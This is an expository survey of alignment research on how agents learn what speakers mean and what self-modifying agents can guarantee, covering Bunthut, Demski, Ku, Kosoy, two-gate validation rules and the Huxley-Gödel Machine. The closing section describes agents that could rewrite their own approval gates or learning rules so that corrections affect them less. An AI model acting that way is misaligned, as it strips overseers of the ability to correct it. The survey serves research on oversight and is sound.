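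## Can an agent learn what a speaker means from what the speaker says about meaning?

Both of Demski's recursive models start from a fixed, literal reading of people's feedback. In February 2021 Bunthut, the commenter who had doubted that Demski's project was coherent, proposed a method that doesn't need one. The agent would start with several guesses about what a speaker's words mean, and favour those that agree best with what the speaker says about meaning.

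People do something similar with an unfamiliar dialect. Suppose a shop manager asks a new driver for a delivery "this evening", and the driver arrives at seven, after the shop has closed. The manager explains that around here, "evening" starts after lunch. The explanation is in the same dialect as the request, so the driver has to interpret the request and the explanation together.

### Two utterances and two readings

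Bunthut's agent has a language in which it can state all its beliefs, including beliefs of the form "this utterance means p". Meaning something is different from implying it. If the manager says "the lorry is late again", the utterance may imply that the supplier is about to lose the contract, but it doesn't mean that. A separate part of the agent forms its beliefs about everything except meaning.

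A hypothesis about meaning assigns probabilities to the things each utterance might mean, including nothing at all. Bunthut's principle is that speakers are the authority on what they mean. So if a good hypothesis interprets a speaker as saying something about their own words, that statement should be true under the hypothesis.

1. Average the hypotheses, weighted by their present probabilities. This gives a mixed reading of each utterance.
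2. For each hypothesis H and each utterance i, combine H's reading of that utterance with the mixed reading of all the others. Let Sᵢ(H) be the probability that the speaker's remarks about meaning are then correct.
3. Multiply these numbers together to get H's score.
4. Multiply each hypothesis's probability by its score, rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1, and start again from step 1.

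In Bunthut's example there are two utterances and two equally likely hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | First utterance (90 per cent likely) | Second utterance (80 per cent likely) |
|---|---|---|
| A | "It's cold" | "What I say about local conditions is always true" |
| B | "It's raining" | "What I say about local conditions is true 60 per cent of the time" |

Under both hypotheses, the utterance means nothing with the remaining probability. The agent's other beliefs give a 10 per cent chance that it is cold and a 30 per cent chance that it is raining.

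On A's reading, the first utterance has a 0.1 chance of meaning nothing, in which case no remark about meaning can be wrong. Otherwise it means "It's cold", and the result depends on the mixed reading of the second utterance.

- With probability 0.2, the second utterance means nothing, so there is no conflict.
- With probability 0.4, the speaker claims to be always right. This is correct only if it is cold, which has a probability of 0.1.
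- With probability 0.4, the speaker claims to be right 60 per cent of the time. Bunthut scores this as 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.42, because the speaker gave 0.6 to being right and 0.4 to being wrong.

So S₁(A) = 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.42) = 0.4672.

For the second utterance, the agent uses A's reading of it and the mixed reading of the first, which is 0.45 for cold, 0.45 for rain and 0.1 for nothing. The claim to be always right is correct if the first utterance means nothing (0.1), if it means "It's cold" and it is cold (0.045), or if it means "It's raining" and it is raining (0.135). These add up to 0.28, so

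S₂(A) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.424.

A's score is therefore 0.4672 × 0.424 = 0.1981, and B's is 0.5536 × 0.5968 = 0.3304. A's probability falls from 50 per cent to 37.5 per cent after one round and 28 per cent after two. With further rounds, the agent becomes practically certain of B.

B wins because rain is more likely than cold and because a modest claim to accuracy is easier to satisfy. B scores higher than A whatever the mixed reading is, so it would win from any starting probability above zero.

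Bunthut defends near-certainty after two utterances as reasonable if the speaker will never say anything else. If the agent expects to hear more, it should run the procedure separately on each possible future conversation and average the results, weighted by how likely each conversation is. This is sensible advice, but the number of possible conversations grows too fast for any real agent to follow it exactly.

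### Readings that confirm themselves

Bunthut expects the correct reading to be a fixed point, where no small reinterpretation would make the speaker's explanations fit better. An agent that starts in its basin of attraction would reach it by repeated updating. Bunthut also thinks there are only a few fixed points, so designers would not need to specify the prior very precisely. That would help, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't reveal what people want.

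But a coherent misreading can be a fixed point too. Suppose the manager says "Order more bread" and then "By 'more' I mean a larger number". On a swapped reading, "more" means fewer and "larger" means smaller. The manager's explanation is true under both this reading and the correct one.

Let w be the agent's probability for the correct reading, and suppose it has no other relevant beliefs. The correct reading of either utterance agrees with the mixed reading of the other with probability w, so its score is w². The swapped reading scores (1 − w)². After one round, the probability of the correct reading is

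w³ / (w³ + (1 − w)³).

An agent that starts with 60 per cent confidence in one reading goes to 77 per cent and then 97 per cent, while an agent that starts at 40 per cent falls to 23 per cent and then 3 per cent. More explanations in the same terms would only make each agent settle faster on the reading it already preferred.

A remark that the agent can check would let it choose between the two readings. If the manager says "we sold more today than yesterday" and the till records show higher sales today, the swapped reading becomes less likely, and the agent also learns what "more" means in an order. This helps less with words such as "should", which people use mainly to make claims that the agent can't check this way.

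A worse fault of the scoring rule is that a hypothesis on which the speaker never says anything meaningful always gets a perfect score of 1, because an utterance that means nothing can't make the speaker wrong. This doesn't show up in Bunthut's example because A and B give each utterance the same chance of meaning nothing. If we add a hypothesis C, on which both utterances mean nothing, and start it at a probability of 1 per cent, its probability rises to about 4 per cent after one round and about 55 per cent after five. Designers could leave C out or penalize it, but then they, not the speaker, would be deciding how much of the speech is meaningful.

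The rule also does not account for deception. It allows for speakers who are often mistaken, as hypothesis B does, but only if they admit it. Suppose a supplier says that the lorry left at six and that he never exaggerates, and the agent thinks the first claim very unlikely. A person would suspect a lie, but Bunthut's agent becomes less confident that the supplier's words mean this and favours readings under which he said something more plausible.

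Bunthut checks the proposal against Demski's criteria for learning norms and thinks it meets most of them, but is doubtful about robust listening. The agent has no literal reading to fall back on, so people's ability to correct it depends on the prior. Bunthut gives no general proof that the procedure converges and no estimate of how large the basins are. Bunthut describes the remaining task as finding a starting theory whose basin is especially large or easy to understand.

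### Meanings to fill in later

Feedback should also keep its meaning when the agent changes its basic concepts. De Blanc proposed handling such ontological crises by matching old states to new ones that behave and look similar. Bunthut relies on language instead. Before adopting new concepts, an agent needs to explain in its old terms what using them involves and why they would be an improvement. It can therefore talk about the new concepts before it thinks in them, just as somebody can say in ordinary English that "1 + 1 = 2" is a theorem of ZFC. Its prior can then include hypotheses under which an utterance means something in the new terms.

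Bunthut borrows Yudkowsky's idea of a promissory note to explain why the agent should take such hypotheses seriously. People often use a word before they know exactly what it refers to. They have some idea of which concepts will eventually explain it and how to apply the word once they have those concepts. People talked about water this way long before anyone knew its chemistry.

The speaker can supply these ideas too. Suppose the manager tells the stock agent not to sell contaminated bread, and that food scientists decide what counts as contaminated. When the agent later learns to distinguish two kinds of bread it used to treat alike, it already knows from the instruction which difference matters. De Blanc's method had no such instruction and could give both kinds the same utility.

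This works best when people can see that a word needs a better definition. Bunthut acknowledges that designers usually worry about changes that begin with the machine. Bunthut replies that people have reasons for wanting their values to survive such a change, for example so that the values can take account of new information. These reasons, Bunthut argues, indicate which changes are needed. Bunthut isn't sure this covers every case. It seems to leave out an agent that changes its concepts gradually through training and never describes the new ones in terms of the old.

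Bunthut then applies the idea to the word "meaning" itself. A designer might ask whether every utterance should count equally in the score, or whether hypotheses should be compared with each other instead of with the mixed reading. Bunthut thinks the designer doesn't have to answer these questions correctly. When people talk about meaning, the agent can take them to be referring to a theory it has yet to work out, and use what they say about a good theory to work it out. It could then correct mistakes in its designers' theory, as long as that theory was not too far off. This goes further than Demski, who had hoped for a formal theory with unusually weak assumptions, because Bunthut suggests that no particular assumption has to be correct.

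Hypothesis C shows that an agent can't correct even a small-looking mistake if the mistake stops it from understanding the correction. To learn that the scoring rule favours meaningless readings, the agent has to understand someone telling it so. If it is already confident of C, it will treat what that person says as meaningless.

Promissory notes also partly answer Bunthut's earlier objection that confused beliefs would have no definite content in Demski's agent. On the new account, a belief can get its content from a theory the agent finds later. But no later theory is likely to make sense of the child's belief in real names for things, so this example remains difficult for the account.

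### Working out why someone chose those words

A speaker's choice of words carries information even if the speaker never mentions meaning. John Wentworth's *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* (2020) illustrates this with a game. Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and wants Bob to know which. She can send only one message, chosen from three that both players know.

| Message | What it could literally mean | What Bob concludes |
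|---|---|---|
| "My object is round" | The circle | The circle |
| "My object is red" | The triangle or the circle, equally likely | The triangle |
| "This is not a pipe" | Any of the three, equally likely | The square |

Bob reasons that if Alice had meant the circle, she would have called it round, so "red" must mean the triangle. He also reasons that she had a better message for either red object than the remark about the pipe, so that remark must mean the square.

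To state this as a calculation, let P₀(X | M) be the probability that Alice has object X, given only the literal content of message M. At each step, Bob goes back to P₀ but rules out any object for which a different message would have done better at the step before:

Pₖ₊₁(X | M) ∝ P₀(X | M) if M maximizes Pₖ(X | M), and 0 otherwise.

In this game the probabilities stop changing after one step. Bob's final beliefs are a fixed point, because Alice's message is the best one for her to send given how he will interpret it. Wentworth warns that a game can have many fixed points. If all three messages were irrelevant remarks about pipes, any of the six ways of assigning them to the objects would work if both players knew the code. The step-by-step calculation would not reach any of them, and Bob would still give each object a probability of one-third.

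Real speakers don't choose their words this carefully, so Wentworth would replace the ideal Alice with a rough model of how people communicate. An AI system could then treat an instruction as evidence of what the speaker wanted. It could also treat its own source code as a message from its programmers, and so notice where the code differed from what they intended. If the code and the model of people were close enough to correct at the start, the system could fix the remaining errors in both.

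A commenter connected this with research on machines that assume people are trying to teach them. That research found that taking people literally can be safer. For example, if Alice has the circle and carelessly says "red", the Bob in the table is certain that she has the triangle, while a Bob who takes her literally still gives the circle an even chance.

Demski's more basic objection was that if designers build in a particular model of communication, the agent can never get beyond it. He agreed that an agent has to recognize communication as an attempt to communicate, and admitted that his own model lacked this. But he would first work out what learning at every level means, and then teach the agent about communication as part of its general education. He allowed that an agent able to reinterpret its own source code might escape the built-in model, but thought this would be very difficult.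 Wentworth largely agreed, and said there was essentially no theory of how an agent would move beyond its first model.

Wentworth also acknowledges that the idea solves "basically none of the core problems of alignment". Designers would still need a good model of people and a way to direct the system towards their values. They would gain some room for error, but an agent that can override anything has no fixed assumptions to fall back on, so it has to start inside the right basin. Bunthut's agent has the same weakness.

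### What a symbol is for

So far, the agent has preferred readings that are coherent or that explain the speaker's choice of words. Neither test defines what makes a reading correct. Demski (2023), in *Teleosemantics!*, adopts the philosophical theory that a symbol means whatever someone or something has optimized it to reflect accurately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes the biological versions of this theory, which usually explain a mental state's content by what natural selection or a similar process selected certain parts of the organism to do.

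The theory is attractive partly because it allows for error. If a stock record lists 40 crates when there are 36, the record is still about the crates, because the staff try to keep it accurate and this time failed. A speaker in *Dialogue on what it means for something to have a function* points out that a brain can represent Santa Claus, who has never caused anything. This is a problem for simpler theories, which say that a symbol means whatever it carries information about, or whatever causes it.

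It also explains why a map represents a town and the town doesn't represent the map, even though each carries the same amount of information about the other. Someone adjusted the map to fit the town. Similarly, a stock record and an order form may both read "40 crates", but staff change the record to match the crates and use the form to change the number of crates.

This could settle the case of the swapped reading. A community corrects people who use "more" to mean fewer, so the swapped reading is wrong however well it fits the manager's two sentences. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski uses the same idea to explain lies. Someone who says "the sun is green today" has not tried to make the sentence accurate, but the sentence still means that the sun is green, because the whole community works to keep those words meaningful. If Demski says "wire" when he means a hose, a listener can correctly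 report both that he means a hose and that "wire" does not mean hose.

The theory is less clear about what counts as optimization. In the Swampman thought experiment, chance assembles a perfect copy of a person in a swamp. If a symbol's meaning depends on its history, Swampman's thoughts mean nothing, at least at first. If it depends only on whether the symbol looks optimized, his thoughts have meaning, but so does a cloud of dust that happens to spell "1+1=2". Demski regards this mostly as a choice between two definitions and draws no firm conclusion.

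The choice would matter to an agent that builds a successor. Suppose the stock agent includes a number in its successor's code to represent how many crates are on the shelves, but the successor mistakenly updates it to match how many crates it has ordered. The number means crates on the shelves if its history determines its meaning, but crates ordered if its present use does. The parent has to choose between these meanings before it can check whether its successor's reports are true.

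Demski also considers agents that choose everything for its consequences. Such an agent might choose its statements for their effect on the listener and never for accuracy, and the statements would then have no meaning in his sense. He doesn't accept this conclusion, because an agent can pursue accuracy as a subgoal, but he would like a more detailed account of how that works. Bunthut's rule also needs such an account, because it relies on what speakers say about their own words.

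### Starting from the brain

An agent could also try to read meanings and values directly from people's brains. June Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) introduces MetaEthical.AI, which defines an ethical goal for an AI system in working code. The code assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including the adult human brains in it.

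The system first looks for the decision algorithm that each brain implements. The algorithm has to match the brain's causal structure and describe its behaviour compactly. The interpretation should also be charitable, portraying the person as coherent and reasonably good at getting what they want. The system then assigns meanings to the algorithm's symbols. The simplest symbols refer to the person's own sensations, and the rest are logical and causal combinations of these. Someone might refer to bread as whatever usually causes a certain smell and taste.

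Armstrong and Mindermann's observer couldn't tell whether a customer who chose white bread wanted it or wanted to avoid it and chose badly. Ku's system has more information, because it also observes how the customer's brain produced the choice. It then applies the principle of charity, which favours the explanation that treats the customer as competent. Charity is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann called for, and Ku built it in instead of having the system learn it from anyone.

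The system goes beyond what people currently want. In *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, Ku defines a person's rational utility function as the one they would arrive at if they made better decisions, by their own standards, about what to value and how to decide. The system simulates many ways the person might develop and gives more weight to those that better satisfy these standards. It gives less weight to changes with unrelated causes, such as noise or mere association, so that the result still reflects the original person. A further rule combines everyone's utility functions into a compromise.

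One questioner asked how the system could tell a distortion from a person's taste, since one person's bias may be another's preference. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's own higher standards. This test works only if the system has identified those standards correctly, which depends on the first stage.

Another questioner pointed out that the compromise ranked outcomes from best to worst but didn't measure how much better one was than another, so it couldn't choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed and planned to rank gambles as well as outcomes. The same questioner noted that the compromise can change if people decide to treat two outcomes as one. Ku replied that the first version takes the system's basic concepts as given, so it does not yet deal with ontology shifts.

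Ku knows of only one step that no computer could carry out exactly, finding the shortest description of something, and says that an approximation could replace it. The other steps are computable in principle but would take far too long on any real machine. When Ku described the testing, about 42 per cent of the procedures, mostly the simpler ones, had an automated test.

Demski (2020), in *Normativity*, worries about approaches that learn only a descriptive notion of human values. Ku's definition goes further because it includes people's standards for changing their values. But it still starts from facts about the brain and a fixed account of how to interpret them, and Demski holds that any such account remains open to criticism.

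In *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021), Ku suggests that one way to criticize it is to check whether people's concept of "ought" matches the theory of ethics in the program. The check uses Ku's theory of how concepts get their meaning, so it might reveal a mistake in the theory of ethics but could easily miss one in the theory of meaning.

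## What can be guaranteed when self-changes are tested rather than proved?

A self-modifying agent can test a change to itself, much as a shop manager might try a new forecaster for a month and compare its forecasts with actual sales. The procedure that makes the comparison must stay fixed while the rest of the agent changes. The agent then doesn't need to prove anything about its successor, but its designers may still want to prove something about the fixed procedure, for instance that it will eventually do nearly as well as an agent that knew the right choices from the start.

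### Rewriting as one more action

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which Kosoy surveys in *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023* (2023), looks for guarantees of this kind. Their usual form is a limit on regret, which for an agent in environment μ is

(expected reward of the best policy for μ) − (expected reward of the agent in μ).

The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it can't avoid some regret. A regret bound limits the regret for every environment in some class. If the bound is good, the average regret per day shrinks towards zero. Bayesian regret is the average regret over environments, weighted by a prior.

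Suppose the stock agent's current forecaster earns 0.6 points a day and a new one might earn 0.5 or 0.7. The agent tries the new one for 30 days and keeps whichever did better. If the new one is worse, the agent loses 3 points during the trial, an average of 0.003 a day over 1,000 days. The worse forecaster might also happen to look better after 30 days. A longer trial makes that less likely, and over a long enough period the average daily loss from the trial is still almost zero.

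Here, the agent treats installing the forecaster like any other action. The agent's code is part of its environment, and it learns the effects of changing that code the same way it learns the effects of placing a large order. It never has to infer that a forecast is right from how the forecaster reasons, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle.

A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* says that any reasonable algorithm for learning from rewards must have Bayesian regret that vanishes in the limit, relative to some natural prior. The commenter thinks this is true of today's neural networks too, although nobody can yet describe the prior or how fast the regret shrinks. Until someone can, the guarantee is of little use to a designer. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* raises a different doubt, that researchers would have to rule out some strange kinds of failure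 directly before they had any chance of proving a regret bound. If so, the bound would not be what made the agent safe.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The 30-day trial works because the agent can later remove the forecaster. A permanent rewrite can be what learning theorists call a trap, a situation from which no later policy can recover.

Suppose the stock agent can install one of two permanent rewrites. In one possible world, the first rewrite earns 1 point a day forever and the second earns nothing, and in another world the rewards are swapped. Leaving the code alone earns 0.5 points a day in both. If the agent can't tell the worlds apart beforehand, its reward averages 0.5 points a day across the two worlds whatever it does. The best policy for each world earns 1 point a day, so in at least one world the agent's regret is at least 0.5 points a day, however long it runs.

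A regret bound therefore needs some assumption about traps. The simplest assumption is that there are none, but this is hard to believe when an agent rewrites itself, because a rewrite may damage the procedure that would have detected the damage. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand decisions to a human adviser. The bound then rests partly on assumptions about the adviser, who in one version must be good at estimating the chances of success.

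Kosoy has also sketched a weaker assumption for agents that improve in stages. The first stage runs a modest algorithm for T₀ steps, with a small chance ε₀ of falling into a trap at each step, where ε₀T₀ is far below 1. For example, a risk of 1 in 100,000 a day adds up to about 1 in 1,000 over 100 days. What the agent learns in each stage has to make the next, more powerful algorithm safe enough to run for a while, and the risks of the later stages have to add up to a small number. Whether they do depends on the world, and the agent can't test this without taking the risks.

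### When flexibility outruns the evidence

Reversible changes may also ruin the agent's ability to learn. If the stock agent judges forecasters by how well they fit last year's sales, a more flexible forecaster never scores worse. A sufficiently flexible one fits every day's sales exactly, including the random variation, and may be useless for predicting tomorrow's.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, worked out when this destroys the standard guarantees of learning theory. They measure the flexibility of a family of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. For example, the family of rules "place a large order if yesterday's sales were above k", with one rule for each value of k, has a VC dimension of 1. For a single day, k can be chosen to give either a large order or a small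 one. But for two days with different sales, no value of k gives a large order after the quieter day and a small one after the busier day.

Suppose a family has VC dimension K and the learner picks the model with the fewest errors on m independent examples. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, its true error rate then exceeds the best in the family by at most

√((K + ln(1/δ)) / m)

with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the source of the data. If we take the constant to be 1 and want to be within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, K = 10 requires about 1,300 examples and K = 100 about 10,300.

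A self-modifying agent can change the family. Let G contain every model in every family that the agent might adopt. The main theorem is that the guarantee survives self-modification exactly when the VC dimension of G is finite. If it is finite, the formula applies to G as a whole. If it is infinite, then for any m there are 2m cases that the agent's models can label in every possible way, so the correct labels for m of them do not rule out any labeling of the other m.

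The first version of the paper limited the VC dimension of each family separately. A family with a single rule has VC dimension 0, but an agent that can switch between all such families can fit anything. The revised version, *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, corrects this by limiting the VC dimension of G.

The agent in this model resembles a Gödel machine with a short-sighted goal, since it makes a change only after proving that the change immediately raises its utility. Suppose its utility rewards fitting the available data, with a slight bonus for flexibility, and a slightly more flexible family is always within reach. The agent can then prove that each move to a more flexible family raises its utility, and it continues until no guarantee remains. Its proofs are correct, but they cover only its score on data it already has.

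An agent that loses the guarantee may still perform well. Large neural networks often do much better than such worst-case formulas predict, as Wang and colleagues accept. But they argue that an agent that keeps adding flexibility on limited evidence can't count on continuing to perform well.

### The two-gate rule

Their remedy is a rule with two conditions for accepting a change. The new models must belong to a reference family whose VC dimension is at most a fixed cap, and the new model must also beat the old one on separate validation data by a clear margin:

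validation error of new ≤ validation error of old − (2ε + τ).

Here ε is large enough that, with high probability, every model in the reference family has a validation error within ε of its true error. When this holds, the old and new models' errors can each be off by at most ε, so the drop in true error is at most 2ε smaller than the drop in validation error. A change that lowers validation error by at least 2ε + τ therefore lowers true error by at least τ.

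For example, if ε is 0.02 and τ is 0.01, a new forecaster must lower the validation error by at least 0.05. If the true error starts at 0.30 and no model in the reference family gets below 0.20, the agent can accept at most ten changes. It can reuse the same validation data each time because ε covers the whole reference family at once. However, the designers must fix the family, the cap and the margin before looking at that data. The rule doesn't ensure that the agent finds the best model in the reference family. The revised theorem compares the final model only with others in the last family the agent adopted.

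Wang and colleagues tested the rule on artificial data in the first version of the paper. In one experiment the learner could raise the degree of a polynomial from 0 to 30, with 150 training examples and 60 validation examples. They flipped 35 per cent of the labels at random, so even an excellent model would often be wrong. A learner that accepted every increase in flexibility that did not raise training loss ended with a test error of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for the two-gate rule. But the cap was 31, and a polynomial of degree 30 in one variable has 31 coefficients, so the cap may never have excluded a model and the validation margin alone could account for the lower error.

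### Fixing failures without breaking successes

Many current systems change only their harness, meaning the prompts, tools and code around a fixed language model. They usually look for changes by studying tasks they failed, but a change that fixes those failures may worsen results on tasks that used to go well. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which such a change is still an improvement overall.

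Let Z be the share of tasks the agent fails now. Let L be the average gain on those tasks multiplied by Z, and let δ be the largest average change, up or down, that the rule allows on the others. The overall gain is at least

L − (1 − Z)δ.

If the stock agent fails a fifth of its tasks and a change adds 0.5 to its average reward on those failed tasks, L is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If its rewards on the other tasks shift by 0.05 on average, it loses at most 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 there, so it gains at least 0.06 overall. Cai and colleagues also call their validation rule "Two-Gate", but its gates are a minimum for L and a maximum for the shift in rewards on other tasks, with allowances for measurement error. With high probability, the guaranteed gains add up over a series of changes.

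The rule stops working as the agent gets better. An agent that earns 0.95 out of a possible 1 can gain at most another 0.05. If it fails 5 per cent of tasks and δ is 0.05, the rule sets aside 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for possible losses, which leaves 0.0025 to cover all measurement error. A second rule, which measures how much each candidate actually loses, can avoid this limit, but in the worst case the minimum number of test runs still doubles whenever the remaining room for improvement halves.

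Cai and colleagues tested their approach on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, with 288 proposed changes. The original validation approved only two, but repeated tests on separate tasks later put about a third of the 288 at or above the target. One rejected change had an estimated L of 0.146, against a target of 0.05. It failed because the lower end of its confidence interval was 0.038, but further runs supported an overall gain of at least 0.056. Just as a Gödel machine ignores improvements it can't prove, an agent that demands strong statistical evidence ignores many that would take too much testing to confirm.

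### Judging an agent by its descendants

Cai and colleagues also construct a case in which a genuine improvement leaves the agent unable to generate another. A test of the new agent's current performance would not reveal this. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) built a system meant to account for this problem. Schmidhuber, who proposed the original Gödel machine, is a co-author.

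The system grows a family tree of coding agents. Each agent can edit its own code to produce a child, while the language model underneath stays the same. Two earlier systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent, favoured parents with high scores on programming tests. The new system looks at an agent's clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. It estimates an agent's promise as

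tests passed by the whole clade / tests taken by the whole clade.

Suppose agent A passes 5 of 10 tests, and its two children pass 2 and 3. Agent B passes 4 of 10, and its two children pass 7 and 8. A has the higher individual score, but B has the higher clade score, which counts an agent's results together with its children's: 19/30, compared with 10/30 for A.

To choose a parent, the program draws a random success rate for each agent from the values that are plausible given its clade's record, then picks the agent with the highest draw. Draws for an agent with few tests vary widely, so it still has a chance of being picked. At each step, the program also decides whether to create a child or test an existing agent once more. After N tests, it creates a child if the tree has no more than N^0.6 agents, which allows about 55 agents after 800 tests.

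According to one theorem, the program could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine if it knew exactly how good the best agent in each clade would turn out to be. The theorem's setting is much simpler than Schmidhuber's original one, because only the final agent's score counts, tests are repeatable, and searching for proofs uses no resources. An agent already running shops can't repeat its tests, because it can't reset the shops after a bad order. The real program also has only an estimate of how good each clade's best agent will be, so the theorem explains the design but doesn't guarantee any of the program's choices.

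The estimate seems informative. Its correlation with the best later performance in a clade, weighted by the number of tests, was 0.78 on one benchmark and 0.63 on the other. The measures used by the earlier systems had correlations between 0.27 and 0.44. All three systems started from the same agent and had up to 800 tests.

| System | 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | Processor-hours | Polyglot | Processor-hours |
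|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are repairs to real software, and those in Polyglot are exercises in several programming languages. The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is two tasks out of 60, so the saving in computing time is the more convincing result.

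In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the system raised the score of an agent based on GPT-5 mini from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. Because the search had used those same tasks, Wang, Piękos and colleagues also tested the agent on 207 tasks from SWE-bench Lite that the search had not included. It solved 40.1 per cent of them, against 34.8 for its original ancestor and 39.6 for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed system using the same model. The improvement over the ancestor therefore carried over to new tasks. The agent solved one more task than SWE-agent, which fits the claim that the system had reached human level at designing such agents.

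### Agents that edit their own values

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) tested something closer to a change of values. An agent based on Claude Opus 5 improved a program over 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes. It began each session by reading an instruction file that included a short statement of values. The statements came from Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, which sets openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence. Under openness, for instance, the agent was to prefer bold changes to small, safe ones. One control group got unrelated text, and another got a sentence stating that the agent had no values. A separate program scored the results on data the agent couldn't see.

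With the statements fixed, openness runs did better across six tasks than runs with no values, and conservation runs did worse. On a contest problem about drawing a polygon, all ten openness runs beat all ten conservation runs.

Liang and colleagues then repeated the polygon task and let the agent revise its values in every session. The average scores were:

| Initial statement | Fixed values | Values the agent could edit |
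|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| Unrelated text | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| **Highest minus lowest** | **60,383** | **20,391** |

The spread was about three times larger when the values were fixed. Only the fall for openness and the rise for conservation were statistically significant. The average over all six groups hardly changed, so editing made the starting values matter less without making the agents better at the task.

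The evidence for a basin of attraction here is thin. The scores moved closer together, but openness still came first and conservation last, and the experiment covered only one task and 15 sessions. In a preliminary reading, the edited statements had grown to several times their original length, and most had become very specific to the task. Two agents may score alike because both have filled their values with advice about polygons. These values were also closer to working habits than to a utility function. The agents could not edit the scoring program, which defined success.

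### Testing the test

Each of these methods relies on a measure that the agent's successes can't confirm. Suppose the stock agent's designers again forget food safety and test every new version on revenue and waste. A thousand versions could pass even if the bread was contaminated. Like Roxanne's notebook, the record of passed tests would look the same whether or not the measure had this fault. A test for contamination would reveal the fault, but somebody would add one only if they already thought food safety mattered.

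The two-gate guarantee also requires that the agent can't rewrite the gates, or that every rewrite keeps the same limits. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) calls this the problem of who guards the guardians, and suggests placing the gates in protected hardware or an external approval system. It points out that regret bounds have the same weakness, because they assume a particular learning rule. If an agent can edit that rule so that corrections affect the agent less, the learning procedure keeps running but the bound no longer applies.

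An agent could pass all its present tests and still have become harder to correct. An experiment meant to illustrate this compared two small models, one trained up to a fixed budget and the other trained past it. Their accuracy was almost the same, 0.917 and 0.915, but the gap between test loss and training loss was 0.030 for the first and 0.058 for the second. Both models then received the same corrective training, which raised accuracy on related new cases by 0.0050 for the first and 0.0044 for the second. That difference is much smaller than the variation between runs, so the experiment is more useful as an example of how correctability might be measured than as evidence that the second model lost any.

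*Position* (Liu and Van Der Schaar, 2025) argues instead that an agent should learn to evaluate and adapt its own ways of learning, because today's self-improvement procedures are too rigid and don't carry over well to new kinds of task. A fixed outer procedure does keep its designers' mistakes. The two-gate theorem allows a compromise in which the agent may edit a gate as long as the new gate enforces the same limits. But something has to check the new gate, and if the agent does so, it has to use its own reasoning to judge a successor's.
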